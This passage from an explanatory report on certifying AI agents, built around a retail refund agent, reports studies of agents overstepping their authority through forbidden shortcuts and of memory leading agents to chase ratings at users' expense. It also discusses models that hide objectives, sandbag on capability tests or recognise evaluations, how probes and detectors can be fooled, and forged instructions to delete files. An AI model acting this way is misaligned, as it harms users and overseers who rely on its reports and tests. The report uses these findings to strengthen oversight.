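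One discovery is also weak grounds for suspending a certificate. An agent exactly at its permitted rate pays one wrong refund a day, and over 90 days the reviewers have a 59% chance of seeing at least one. A rule that suspended the certificate at the first sighting would therefore probably suspend this agent's, even though the agent is compliant. Waiting for a second sighting lowers that chance to 23%, but then a bad agent pays about 200 wrong refunds before its certificate is suspended.

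The retailer can find failures sooner if its reviewers read only conversations that end in a refund. There are about 2,000 of these a day, and they include every wrong refund. If the same reviewers read 100 of them a day, they cover 5% of refunds instead of 1%, and they see the first failure after about two days and 20 wrong refunds.

Automatic refund counts help catch sudden surges in misuse. If someone posts a working trick and 1,000 people use it in an afternoon, the number of refunds rises by half and an alarm can stop the agent within minutes. But the daily count varies by about 40 through chance alone, so it would not reveal nine extra wrong refunds a day.

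Growing memory is the worst case. Suppose it raises the failure rate steadily from 1 to 10 in 10,000 over the 90 days. Reviewers who read a random 1% can expect to see their first failure around day 36, when about 100 failures will again have occurred. No single day's change would have caused the certificate to lapse. Monitoring alone would probably find the problem late, which is a strong reason to test old memory before the sale and to limit the memory's age in the certificate.

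### The European rules

European law already combines a fixed term with reassessment after changes. The EU's AI Act sets requirements for high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants. The refund agent probably falls outside this category, but the rules show how legislators have handled the same problem.

The Act requires high-risk systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and to "perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle" (*Article 15*, artificialintelligenceact.eu). The article specifies no failure rate and leaves measurement to benchmarks that the Commission is supposed to encourage.

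The European Commission's *Article 15* page also covers systems that continue to learn after release, whose developers must reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs feed back into later inputs. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) describes such feedback loops as one cause of distribution shift, in which the data a system receives no longer resemble the data used to build or test it. A refund agent has such a loop if it stores its decisions and consults them later.

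The European Commission's *Article 43* requires a high-risk system that has passed its conformity assessment, the check that it meets the Act's requirements, to undergo a new one after a "substantial modification". The European Commission's *Recital 128* includes any change that may affect compliance, such as a new operating system or software architecture, and any change of intended purpose. For systems that continue to learn, changes don't count as substantial if the provider specified them in advance, documented them and included them in the first assessment.

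Certificates also have a maximum term. Under the European Commission's *Article 44*, they last up to five years for systems covered by the product laws listed in the Act's Annex I, and up to four years for the uses listed in Annex III. The provider can extend them after a reassessment. If the system stops meeting the requirements, the body that issued the certificate must suspend, withdraw or restrict it, unless the provider corrects the problem by a deadline.

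Of the eight groups of uses in Annex III, only biometrics can require one of these certificates. For the other seven, including employment and education, providers assess their own systems under Article 43, without an outside body.

Most of this has little practical effect yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, postponed the requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 15, to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. The postponement doesn't mention the part of the Act that contains Articles 43 and 44, so those articles appear to have applied since August 2026, more than a year before the requirements an assessor would check take effect. The new law didn't change the text of Articles 15 and 44, and in Article 43 it changed only the paragraph on Annex I products. It also lists "Agentic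 AI" among the technologies for which assessment bodies can seek designation.

The amended Act gives developers a reason to avoid changing old systems. A high-risk system already on the market when the requirements start to apply is exempt until its design changes significantly. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes an exception for systems intended for public authorities, which must comply by August 2030 even if their design stays the same. A company with an old hiring tool could therefore avoid the new requirements for years by not making significant changes to its design.

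What counts as a substantial modification remains uncertain. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from a think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, considers a retailer with a certified tool for ranking job applicants. If the retailer starts using the tool to judge its own employees for promotion and adds video analysis, the change is probably substantial. The answer is less clear if the retailer only retrains the tool on recent applications or lowers the score needed for the shortlist.

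CERRE also considers a vendor that replaces the underlying model with a newer one, as happens to the refund agent in week three. In its view, the need for reassessment depends on whether the first assessment anticipated such an update or the exemption for learning systems covers it. Providers can therefore choose a broad first assessment, which costs more but makes later updates easier, or a narrow one, which leaves more reassessment for later, possibly for somebody else to do. In June 2026 the Commission was still preparing guidelines on the question.

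### The American plan for medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) centres its approach to AI in medical devices on changes agreed in advance. In 2022 Congress authorised the agency to approve a "predetermined change control plan" together with a device. The manufacturer can then make the changes described in the plan without applying again for each one.

In guidance finalised in December 2024, the FDA asks manufacturers for a description of the planned modifications, a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. It recommends that the modifications be few, specific and testable by the manufacturer, and the device must keep its intended use. If a modification fails its test, the manufacturer should not release it and should record the failure.

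The FDA's method suits the refund agent's new model better than the European exemption does, because it clearly covers a single planned replacement as well as continuous learning. The FDA also reads the plan before the first change. In Europe, most providers of Annex III systems will assess their own plans, so the company that wants to make the changes also decides whether the plan is strict enough.

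A good plan can still miss effects on other systems. CERRE describes a hospital where one AI system scores patients' surgical risk, and others use the score to advise on anaesthetic doses and decide when to warn ward staff. The first system's provider recalibrates it under an agreed plan, and it becomes more accurate for elderly patients. But the scores now mean something slightly different, so the other systems may perform worse even though nobody has changed them. The refund agent would face the same problem if it relied on another company's fraud score. A plan should therefore require tests of the whole agentic system, with its current suppliers, whenever any part changes.

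### Permanent lapse or empty renewal

The obvious objection is that vendors update their agents too often for any of this to work. If updates arrive every U days and each reassessment takes R days, a certificate that lapses on change is valid for this share of the time:

1 − R/U, or never if R is at least as long as U

If the system is updated monthly and each reassessment takes one week, the certificate is valid about 77% of the time. If updates come every two weeks and reassessment takes four, it is never valid. The retailer would soon learn to ignore the status, because it would lapse after every update whether or not the agent had become less robust.

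The vendor can avoid the gap by testing each new version before release and keeping the old one running until the new one passes. This delays improvements by R days but keeps a certified version running throughout. The old model must remain available, so a vendor that rents its model needs a contract that guarantees this. The approach fails if the model's developer changes a hosted model without notice, so the contract should prohibit that too. AIUC lists change-notification obligations among the evidence a bank might collect about a provider.

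The opposite worry is that frequent reassessment becomes a formality. Monthly full audits are too expensive, since Brundage and colleagues loosely estimate that even an AAL-1 audit of a frontier developer costs $300,000 to $600,000. Repeated automatic tests are affordable, but each new version is another chance for a bad one to pass by luck. With 12 updates a year, keeping the chance that any bad version passes to 5% for the whole year takes about 55,000 clean conversations per update instead of 30,000. At 10 cents each, those conversations cost about $66,000 a year, plus the cost of judging the results. That is a serious expense for a small vendor but manageable for a company whose agent pays out $80,000 a day.

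The certifier should be careful with the fast track for "minor" updates that Feng and colleagues suggest. In Zhu and colleagues' simulations, the same new model was harmless with one memory system and did serious damage with another, so the size of an update is a poor guide to its effect. It seems safer to skip only the tests that an update can't affect, such as those of a refund cap in payment software that nobody has changed. The certifier could also occasionally include a deliberately damaged version among the systems it tests, to check that the tests still work.

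Security repairs need separate treatment. If the vendor learns that a certain phrase makes the agent pay strangers, under a strict lapse rule it would lose the certificate by fixing the problem, which gives it a reason to leave the certified version alone. The plan could let the vendor install an emergency repair at once, with a lower refund limit, say $50, until the tests are finished.

A certificate that lapses when the system changes still needs an expiry date, because attackers keep learning and can eventually defeat an agent that nobody has changed. The speed at which new attacks appear is a better basis for that date than the four or five years in European law.

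## Fifth view: no certificate should promise more than its tests can show

A certificate with an expiry date still contains a forecast, and people who hold a fifth view doubt that a certifier has grounds for one. They accept that tests, audits, payment caps and retests produce useful evidence, but object that the statement the certifier signs often claims more than the evidence supports.

*Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) makes this case in detail. It mainly discusses laws on the most capable AI models, but its argument is about evidence, so much of it also applies to a refund agent.

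### Why a clean record can't prove an absence

Seth and Sankarapu sort claims by whether tests of behaviour can support them. The table adds examples for the refund agent.

| Type of claim | Can tests of behaviour support it? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on bias, or robustness to specified changes | Yes | The agent follows the policy when customers misspell words |
| A capability is present | Yes | The agent can handle a return in Spanish |
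| There is no hidden objective | No | The agent isn't approving doubtful claims to raise its customer ratings |
| There is no deception | No | The agent never misreports why it paid |

Suppose the vendor trained the agent partly on customer ratings. One possible result is an agent that simply follows the refund policy. Another is an agent that approves doubtful claims to please customers, but follows the policy whenever it expects somebody to check. If the second agent recognises every test, both produce the same transcripts. In terms of odds:

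odds of a hidden aim after testing = odds before × P(clean record, if the aim exists) ÷ P(clean record, if it doesn't)

If an agent hides its aim perfectly, the two probabilities are equal, so the odds stay the same no matter how many conversations the tester runs.

This is strictly true only of perfect concealment. If the agent revealed a hidden aim in 1 test conversation in 1,000, it would have only a 0.7% chance of getting through 5,000 of them undetected, and a clean record would be strong evidence against such an aim. But the tester doesn't know how often a hidden aim would show. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) gives a formal condition for hiding an ability. A system can do so if it can draw every distinction its evaluator draws, but exhaustive testing will expose it if it misses any of them. So an argument from behaviour alone that a model lacks an ability has to assume that the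 model is cooperating.

This problem has already arisen in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough. Google DeepMind argued from test results that a model lacked the abilities needed to scheme, or secretly pursue its own aims. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) concludes that the results did not justify the conclusion as strongly as DeepMind stated it. Part of the argument was circular, because a model with even modest strategic awareness would have both the means and a motive to do badly on tests for that awareness.

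Hidden knowledge can also look like missing knowledge when the model has no motive to hide it. Developers use "unlearning" methods to try to remove dangerous knowledge from a model, and its test scores on that subject then fall. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined models after such training and found that most of the methods they tried appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it.

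### Fragile assurance and the audit gap

Seth and Sankarapu call a safety claim fragile if an independent party can't reproduce the check under comparable conditions, or if the evidence is of the wrong kind to support the claim. A fragile claim may still be true. A vendor's claim of 99.9% accuracy based on private tests is fragile for the first reason. A claim of no hidden objectives based on 30,000 clean conversations is fragile for the second, even if anyone can rerun the conversations.

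Their second term, the audit gap, compares two levels of access to a model. A is the level required for the evidence that a law or guideline accepts, and V is the level that independent evaluators can normally get. Both use a five-step scale: using the model, reading documents about it, seeing some of its internals under controlled conditions, having its full weights and training data, and inspecting it with the powers of a state. A law is green if V is at least as high as A, amber if an arrangement for controlled access could close the gap, and red if the access it needs is not in use at scale.

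They applied this to 21 texts. Seventeen are laws, guidelines and other instruments from 13 jurisdictions, and four are for comparison, including a vetoed Californian bill and the AI companies' own safety frameworks. In their table, sixteen are amber and three are red. The red ones are California's SB-53, the vetoed bill, and the EU AI Act's articles on human oversight, providers' duties and conformity assessment. A United Nations resolution has no colour. Only Singapore's AI Verify is partly green, because the claims in its test toolkit are mostly limited, such as robustness to specified inputs.

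Much of this depends on judgement. Seth and Sankarapu checked only four of the 21 rows against the original legal texts and relied on secondary sources for the others. Their discussion refers to four red rows, but the table has three. They also acknowledge that V depends partly on what an evaluator should be able to obtain.

More seriously, the colours don't follow from the definition. According to the table, Japan's guidelines accept evidence from tests of behaviour, which evaluators can already run, so the definition would make them green, but they are marked amber. SB-53 is red and the EU's rules for the most capable general-purpose models are amber, though both have the same access code. SB-53 asks developers to report how they assess catastrophic risks and to disclose critical incidents within 15 days. Seth and Sankarapu infer that such a report means little unless the developer can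 rule out hidden objectives, and they mark the law red because the evidence it asks for can't do that. But they concede in an appendix that a legislature may only have wanted a documented process. The inventory is therefore better read as an interpretation of 21 texts than as a measurement, though the argument about hidden objectives doesn't depend on it.

### Promises about next quarter

The same reasoning applies to time. "At most 1 wrong refund in 10,000 conversations, in any week until 29 May" implies that nothing will push the rate above the limit before 29 May, but a tester who finishes in February cannot examine conversations from April. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) makes a comparison with ordinary software testing, which establishes only that a program meets its specification on the paths the tests exercised.

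*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) puts this mathematically, for models whose behaviour depends on a hidden condition that is rare in testing and common in use. If the condition appears in a share ε of test trials, a tester who runs m trials can expect to meet it mε times. When that number is small, no method that uses only inputs and outputs can reliably estimate the risk in use.

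The same arithmetic applies to everyday conditions. Suppose 1 in 100,000 simulated conversations is about a parcel strike. In a test of 30,000 conversations, mε is 0.3, so there is a 74% chance that none of them is about a strike. Then couriers strike in April, and 5% of customers write in about it. If the agent wrongly refunds all of them, it makes 500 mistakes a day, while the certificate allows one a day.

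A tester who thinks of strikes can add 3,000 strike conversations and remove the problem. The sceptics are concerned with conditions nobody thought of. More testing of the same kind is unlikely to reveal these, as with the customers a simulator can't imitate. The mathematical result covers the worst case and is not evidence that a particular agent has such a weakness. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* presents the result as a reason to add other safeguards, including design constraints and monitoring during use. For example, a daily refund limit works during a strike even if nobody foresaw the strike.

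The forecast is harder still because models can sometimes tell tests from real use, as Seth and Sankarapu note, so good behaviour in tests may not carry over to real use. Attackers also adapt to published defences, and Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* acknowledges that future attackers may be more sophisticated than its testing methods could simulate. Unintended drift can raise the failure rate even without deception or attack.

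### The UK government's position

The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) leaves certification of AI products outside its scope, so it takes no position on whether a refund agent should have a certificate. Sceptics might cite its use of the word "premature", but the government was describing the immediate creation of a regulated body and professional standard for people who assess AI.

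The government considered two other schemes, a quality mark for the methods that assessors use and accreditation for the firms themselves. It called both promising but thought the market was "not yet mature enough" to get their full benefits. Best practice is still developing, so certifying a method might suggest a consensus that doesn't exist, and a fixed certificate would make methods harder to update. Certification can also be slow. The government cited a survey about the Common Criteria, a scheme for certifying the security of IT products, in which approval took six months to a year on average. These objections concern assessors' methods, but they also apply to a certificate for an agent, because it has to rely on those methods.

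There has been a little progress since then, though none of it amounts to a British scheme for certifying agents. techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026) describes the launch in June of an AI Assurance Consortium, chaired by BCS, the professional body for computing. In its first year the consortium is supposed to produce a voluntary code of ethics, a skills framework and a map of the information assessors need. According to techUK's *One year on*, that work is under way, and the National Physical Laboratory leads a new Centre for AI Measurement. In *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI*, BCS's chief executive describes registrations and certifications as something for the profession to hold "ultimately". UKAS, the national accreditation service, is developing accreditation for bodies that certify AI management systems under ISO/IEC 42001.

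### Evidence from inside the model

If behaviour can't distinguish a hidden aim from an absent one, the model's internal workings might. Seth and Sankarapu propose a voluntary trial that would combine three kinds of evidence:

- A **linear probe** is a simple classifier that reads the numbers a model computes internally (its activations) and predicts whether a given concept is present.
- **Activation patching** replaces some of those numbers with ones from a different input, to find out which parts of the model cause a behaviour.
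- A **before-and-after comparison** checks whether the relevant structure appeared during safety training.

An independent verifier would reproduce all three in a secure computing environment that keeps the model's weights secret. Someone other than the developer would set minimum scores beforehand. The verifier would have a fixed computing budget, perhaps one day on one H100 chip, and would publish the result even if it could not reproduce the evidence. Seth and Sankarapu think the simpler parts are feasible for models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, but not yet for the largest ones.

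In the best result they cite, probes for deception caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. On the refund agent's traffic, that would mean about 100 false alarms a day, which reviewers could manage. But most wrong refunds probably involve no deception, and the probe would not catch an agent that mistakenly concluded that the photograph shows the right lamp.

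The trial also requires every claim to take the form "the model reliably does this in that context", with a set of test cases to decide it. This form suits "reliably refuses to help make a biological weapon" but seems to exclude "has no hidden objective", the kind of claim for which Seth and Sankarapu say internal evidence is necessary.

Anthropic has probably used more of these tools than most certifiers could. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the company's interpretability team has moved away from trying to explain models completely and towards research likely to help safety work immediately or in the next 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team described a similar move a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Lindsey also writes that improving and evaluating monitors that read a model's internal activity has become more urgent,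 so Anthropic evidently considers them unfinished.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one such tool. One model turns an activation into a written description, and another tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards accurate rebuilding, which pushes the descriptions to be informative, but it doesn't directly reward them for being faithful. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested and didn't say so. Without them, an auditor would have taken the good behaviour in those tests at face value.

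Finding no misalignment is much less useful than finding some. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, quoted in Henry's *Whatever the Odds* (2026), hopes that interpretability can "*demonstrate* misalignment, but failure to do so tells us little". Tests of behaviour have the same asymmetry. For now, evidence from inside a model could justify refusing or withdrawing a certificate, but not certifying that the model has "no hidden objectives". Seth and Sankarapu partly anticipate this problem. They say the strongest objection to their proposal is that internal evidence might become a new kind of fragile assurance, since a developer could train a model to satisfy the probe. If the trial fails, they want governments to ask developers to support narrower claims.

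There is still reason to keep working on these tools, because the alternative is getting worse. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) finds that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. Its *Technical primer* (2026) adds that many monitoring techniques are new and their limits poorly understood.

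### The case for certifying anyway

Most businesses don't need a certificate about hidden objectives. The retailer wants to know whether refunds follow the policy, and reviewers can count the ones that don't. Seth and Sankarapu agree that tests are often adequate for narrow claims with moderate consequences. Even if the refund agent has a hidden objective, such as getting high ratings, the harm consists of wrong refunds, and the payment software caps their cost. This argument seems right for the refund agent but is less convincing for an agent whose failures no cap can limit.

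Imperfect certificates can also be a large improvement on the vendor's word. Suppose one in five agents on the market fails in 1 of every 1,000 conversations, and the others fail in 1 of every 100,000. A bad agent has a 0.7% chance of completing 5,000 test conversations without a failure, and a good one has a 95% chance. A retailer that buys only agents that passed this test reduces its chance of getting a bad one from 20% to about 0.2%, even though 5,000 conversations are far too few to establish the sample certificate's limit. The test doesn't help with a weakness that both kinds of agent conceal equally well, or with one that first appears in April.

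Waiting for better science also has a drawback. techUK, which represents technology companies and leads the consortium's industry group, reports that investors already require evidence of assurance and that insurers consider it when deciding on cover. If careful certifiers refuse to sign anything, investors and insurers will rely on marketing material and less careful certifiers. This is a good argument against banning certificates. It has less force against the sceptics, who are asking only for narrower wording, because a certifier can make that change immediately.

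### Wording for the refund agent

A sceptic could not sign this version, however well the tests went:

> Version 4.2 is robust and has no hidden objectives. It will send at most 1 wrong refund in 10,000 conversations in any week until 29 May, including when customers try to deceive it.

The version below uses invented results and describes the same agent. It reports what happened in the tests, and its only promise about the future concerns the certifier's own conduct, which the certifier controls. A sceptic could sign it:

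> Between 10 and 24 February, we tested version 4.2, in the retailer's configuration, in 30,000 independent simulated conversations of the types listed in the annex, with up to 90 days of simulated memory. Our reviewers caught all 300 errors we planted and found no wrong refunds by the agent. If its failure rate in these conversations had been above 1 in 10,000, we would have had less than a 5% chance of seeing a result this good. The payment software rejected all 500 refunds above $200 that we attempted. We did not test other types of conversation, other attacks or later versions, and we make no prediction about the failure rate after 24 February. Until 29 May, we will review 4,750 randomly chosen live conversations a week, and we will suspend this certificate if we find two wrong refunds in any week.

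## Do agents that pass at first stay within their limits later?

The sceptic's certificate includes no prediction beyond the last day of testing. There is little evidence on whether certifiers need to be that cautious. Researchers have measured agents over dozens of steps within a task, over hundreds of steps with a growing memory, and over months in which a hosted model could change while keeping the same name. They have usually studied one of these at a time, mostly in simulations, and often with models that are now old.

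### Long runs

Agents can exceed their authority without any attacker. Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, give the example of an agent that has to draft a follow-up email. It already has the contact record it needs, but it also looks up private customer records and searches a manager's mailbox to improve the draft. They describe an agent's authority as a boundary with four parts:

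B = (D, T, S, H)

The boundary covers the data the agent may read (D), the tools it may use (T), the scope of its task (S) and how long it may keep going (H). "Authorization drift" occurs when the agent takes at least one action in a run that crosses this boundary, in pursuit of the user's goal and without an outside instruction to do so. "Overstepping" is a clearer word for this, because it happens within one session and "drift" can suggest behaviour that changes over weeks.

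Cao and colleagues tested 13 models on 648 tasks they had built. Each task could be completed using a permitted but laborious method, but also offered a tempting shortcut that was forbidden.

| Model | Completed the task | Overstepped | Completed it without overstepping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 92.5% | 60.5% | 37.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.3% | 57.1% | 39.9% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 91.7% | 54.7% | 41.8% |
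| Qwen3.5-9B | 91.1% | 46.5% | 49.6% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 90.3% | 45.0% | 50.7% |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 91.9% | 43.4% | 52.7% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 70.7% | 38.9% | 42.6% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 82.9% | 32.3% | 54.9% |
| Mistral-Small-3.1-24B | 81.3% | 25.0% | 62.3% |
| Ministral-3-14B | 82.5% | 23.6% | 62.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 62.7% | 16.8% | 53.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 38.8% | 12.4% | 33.8% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 26.9% | 2.9% | 25.1% |

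A buyer who compared only completion rates would have picked the model that overstepped its limits most often, because it also completed the most tasks. Llama-4-Maverick rarely overstepped, but it completed few tasks. The shortcuts were mostly unnecessary, since in 86% of the tasks analysed, at least one run finished the job without overstepping.

These rates come from tasks designed to tempt the agent, and Cao and colleagues say the rates are not estimates of how often agents overstep in ordinary use. They kept a task only if at least two of eight trial runs included a forbidden shortcut. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B was one of the two models used in those trial runs, which may have inflated its rate. A person who checked 20 of the tasks judged the permitted route feasible in only 14.

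The most important result for a certifier is that the models behaved consistently when the tasks were repeated. Over four runs, the standard deviation of each model's overall rate was below 2 percentage points. When one of the three worst models overstepped on a task at least once, it overstepped in about 83% to 86% of its runs on that task. This is fairly good news, because a failure that recurs so reliably should show up in a test before the sale. But the retailer can't tell from these runs whether an agent that behaves well in March will start overstepping in May.

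The test has to let each run finish, because when agents went beyond the task or kept working too long, they mostly did so in the second half. They tended to read forbidden data earlier, between 20% and 50% of the way through a run.

A certificate also has to report completed work, not just violations. When Cao and colleagues used software that made Qwen3.6-35B-A3B plan before acting, the model's overstepping rate fell from 61% to 8%. But its success rate in runs where it didn't overstep also fell, from 94% to 23%.

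Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026), in *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, measured how an agent's risk of failing changes from step to step. They adapted a psychology experiment in which a child can eat one marshmallow now or wait and get two. The agent had 20 steps, and at each one it could take a small reward and end the run or keep waiting. Across 84,540 runs with eight models, agents took the small reward in 14,025 (about 17%). The hazard (the share of remaining runs in which the agent took the small reward at a given step) was highest at the start, at about 6%, and then stayed low.

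The average combines three patterns. The risk of failure stayed nearly constant for GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite failed mostly at the start, and Llama 3.1 8B and Devstral Small became vulnerable again late in the run. A ten-step test would have made the last two look more robust than they were. A certifier therefore can't assume that an agent's risk falls after the early steps.

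The experiment is weak evidence about whether agents keep rules, because its rules allowed the agent to eat the marshmallow at any time. The models are also small or old, and the experiment's 20 steps take only minutes. But telling the agent to play a child rather than an adult multiplied its odds of eating the marshmallow at any given step by 8.65. The retailer's choice of persona could therefore matter more than the length of the conversation.

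Agents succeed less often on longer tasks. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) tested ten open models on 396 tasks that would take a person from under five minutes to over two hours. Each model attempted each task three times in each of two set-ups, for 23,392 completed runs. In the basic set-up, average success was 76.3% on the shortest tasks, then 59.8%, 50.5% and 52.1% as the tasks got longer. GLM-4.5 Air had the best score on short tasks (94.9%) but fell to 66.7% on the longest, behind three other models.

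Scores fell much more for some types of work than for others. On a scale from 0 to 1 that gives credit for partly finished tasks, they fell from 0.90 to 0.44 in software engineering but only from 0.74 to 0.71 in document processing.

Errors accumulate over a long run, but the long-task results from Khanal and colleagues don't support their conclusion that success falls faster than it would if every step carried the same independent risk. They assume that a long task has about four times as many steps as a short one. If the risk per step were constant and independent, each model's score on short tasks would then predict its success on long ones, with an average of about 46%. The actual average was 50.5%, and eight of the ten models did better than predicted.

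### Memory

In Khanal and colleagues' second set-up, the agent had a notepad and saw its full contents at every step. The notepad improved none of the ten models on the two longest groups of tasks. They count six models as worse and four as unchanged, but two of the six lost only 0.03 on the 0-to-1 scale, and one of the four lost the same amount. The largest loss was 0.14, for Kimi K2.5. Writing and rereading notes used up steps and space that the agent needed for the task. The result is a reason not to add memory by default, but each notepad lasted for only one task, so the experiment doesn't show what three months of customer notes would do.

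*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) comes closer to the refund agent's situation, because its agents stored and reused experience from earlier tasks. Every 20 steps, the researchers measured how often attacks succeeded against agents in a simulated household. Although every stored experience came from a harmless task, attacks soon succeeded much more often, and no model returned to its original level of safety. The success rates levelled off at first, but safety declined further in runs of more than 800 steps.

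If much of this decline happens early, a laboratory can produce it in tests before the agent is sold, which is useful to a certifier. But a test that stops when the rate levels off may miss a later decline.

Memory can also do harm suddenly. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) reports that several models gave some unsafe responses when they had a memory of past successes and failures, but none without it. It also describes agents that learned from memory to pursue good scores at the expense of the user's real interest. If the refund agent's notes record five stars after every refund and one star after every refusal, the agent might start approving doubtful claims. The researchers found that particular incidents in memory could trigger such behaviour, so a monitor that looks for a gradual trend might miss it. They wrote some of the memories by hand, so the results show that the problem can occur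 but not how often it would.

*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) explains why memory weakens the usual argument that an agent is safe. If an agent forgets everything between tasks, its designer needs to show only that the current instructions are clean and the current actions authorised. That isn't enough once the agent keeps records. An attacker can plant a note that takes effect long after the attacker has left, a stored password can remain after permission to use it has ended, and an old summary that matches the search better can outweigh new evidence.

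Ding and colleagues reviewed 435 works, and more of them concerned how agents store and find information than how to govern, repair or remove it. Evidence that memory causes problems is therefore easier to find than evidence about how well people can correct them. Al-Tawaha and colleagues saw far fewer violations when memory favoured recent messages, so memory design evidently matters too.

### Weeks of operation

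The most alarming figures about long-term drift are projections from a simulation rather than observations of working agents, so they depend on the model's assumptions. In *Agent Drift*, Rath (2026) modelled 847 workflows and projected that task success would fall from 87.3% in stable systems to 50.6% in drifting ones. Half of the simulated systems that drifted began to do so within 73 interactions.

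One of the results is also partly circular. Rath sorted the simulated systems by a stability score that included how often people had to intervene, then found that the unstable systems needed about three times as many interventions. These numbers don't belong in a certificate or in an argument against one.

*Springdrift* (Brady, 2026) describes a real 23-day deployment of one agent with one operator. The agent worked on 19 of those days. Its log has 494 entries, of which 383 record success, 97 partial success and 14 failure. The software wrote the entries, and Brady did not rigorously check their accuracy. Brady was also still adjusting the safety thresholds and trying different models, so there was no fixed agent whose stability anyone could measure.

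The deployment is more useful as an example of good record-keeping. The agent detected that questions from its own sub-agents were reaching it as if the operator had typed them. Brady confirmed the flaw and removed the tool responsible. Brady could also reconstruct individual decisions afterwards because the system never deletes or changes log entries.

### Hosted models that change behind an unchanged name

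Companies that host models can change the weights, safety policies or servers without changing the address that a customer's software calls. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) cites routing errors that affected up to 16% of requests in one case. If a vendor rents its model, its agent might therefore change even though the version number stays the same.

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) provides the best measurement of how often this happens. Every hour for more than four months, the researchers requested a single token from each of 189 addresses at ten companies and looked for shifts in the probabilities the model assigned. They found 37 suspected changes at 29 addresses. If changes arrive at a steady rate, roughly one address in nine would change during a 90-day certificate.

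Of the 37 changes, 34 affected models with public weights, which buyers might expect to be more stable. The count depends on how many models of each kind the researchers could monitor, so it doesn't show that closed models are safer. A detected change may also be harmless. The researchers asked two of the companies about the changes. Both declined to give details, and one, Nebius AI, said it makes changes regularly.

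Whether such changes affect an agent's conduct is harder to measure. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (Leong, 2026) tested how often agents followed forged instructions to delete files. The clearest comparison used the same model name (GPT-4.1), system prompt and type of attack. With each reply, the provider returned a code identifying the servers and settings behind it. The agent attempted the deletion in 1 of 126 trials under one code and in 16 of 74 under another.

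The gap between 0.8% and 21.6% is too large to be due to chance if the trials were independent. A vendor could test an agent on one group of servers while customers use another group on which it behaves much worse. Testers should therefore spread their conversations over several days and record these codes, and the certificate should report the results for each code separately.

Leong's comparisons between dates are less informative. GPT-5.4 attempted the deletion in every trial in July and in none of 150 on 19 August, but the test script and wording had changed. Three sessions with GPT-4.1-mini on one day gave rates between 97% and 99%, so the behaviour can be stable over a few hours. These results justify retesting, but they can't show how fast hosted models drift.

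Continuous checking has been expensive. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) reports that an earlier project, which ran benchmarks on five hosted models every day, stopped after 40 days because of the cost. The paper's own method costs much less because it uses only the first word of each reply.

### Could an agent keep drifting despite correction?

If drift is visible, the vendor can repair the agent and continue. Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal examine a more worrying possibility, which they call the Alignment Drift Hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, an AI system that starts out aligned (following its developer's intentions) will generally become misaligned after enough modifications, even if people keep selecting versions that do well on fixed, imperfect tests.

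The argument is that good behaviour depends on a fairly specific arrangement of an agent's memory and weights, so random changes to them are more likely to disrupt it than preserve it. Developers can correct the agents that visibly go wrong, but a corrected agent may drift again. Failures that the tests miss go uncorrected and accumulate.

A small calculation shows how this works. Suppose a share d of the good agents goes wrong each month, the tests miss a share u of those, and developers repair all the others. After n months, the share of agents with a hidden failure is

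1 − (1 − du)ⁿ

If d is 5% and u is 10%, that share is about 1.5% after three months and 26% after five years. Renewing the certificate every quarter with the same tests wouldn't lower the share, because those tests can't detect the remaining failures.

The calculation assumes that all agents drift at the same rate. Clymer and colleagues simulated 10,000 agents, each with its own tendency to drift and its own chance of being caught. Misalignment grew only with the logarithm of the number of rounds, because the tests removed the agents that drifted fastest. When the starting population had fewer slow-drifting agents, much more misalignment built up before growth slowed. Nobody knows which starting population resembles real agents.

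They also modelled what happens when developers train a system against a detector. Each correction improved the system a little but also made the detector slightly less accurate, until it detected good behaviour that wasn't there. When they assumed that fooling the detector also damaged the system's abilities, alignment no longer collapsed.

The strongest reply is that hidden misalignment is also a specific arrangement, since an agent has to behave badly while still passing every test. Random changes should disturb that as easily as they disturb good behaviour, so the hypothesis needs a reason why agents would move mostly towards hidden misalignment. One possible reason is that many more goals are compatible with hidden misalignment than with real alignment, but Clymer and colleagues know of no test of this claim.

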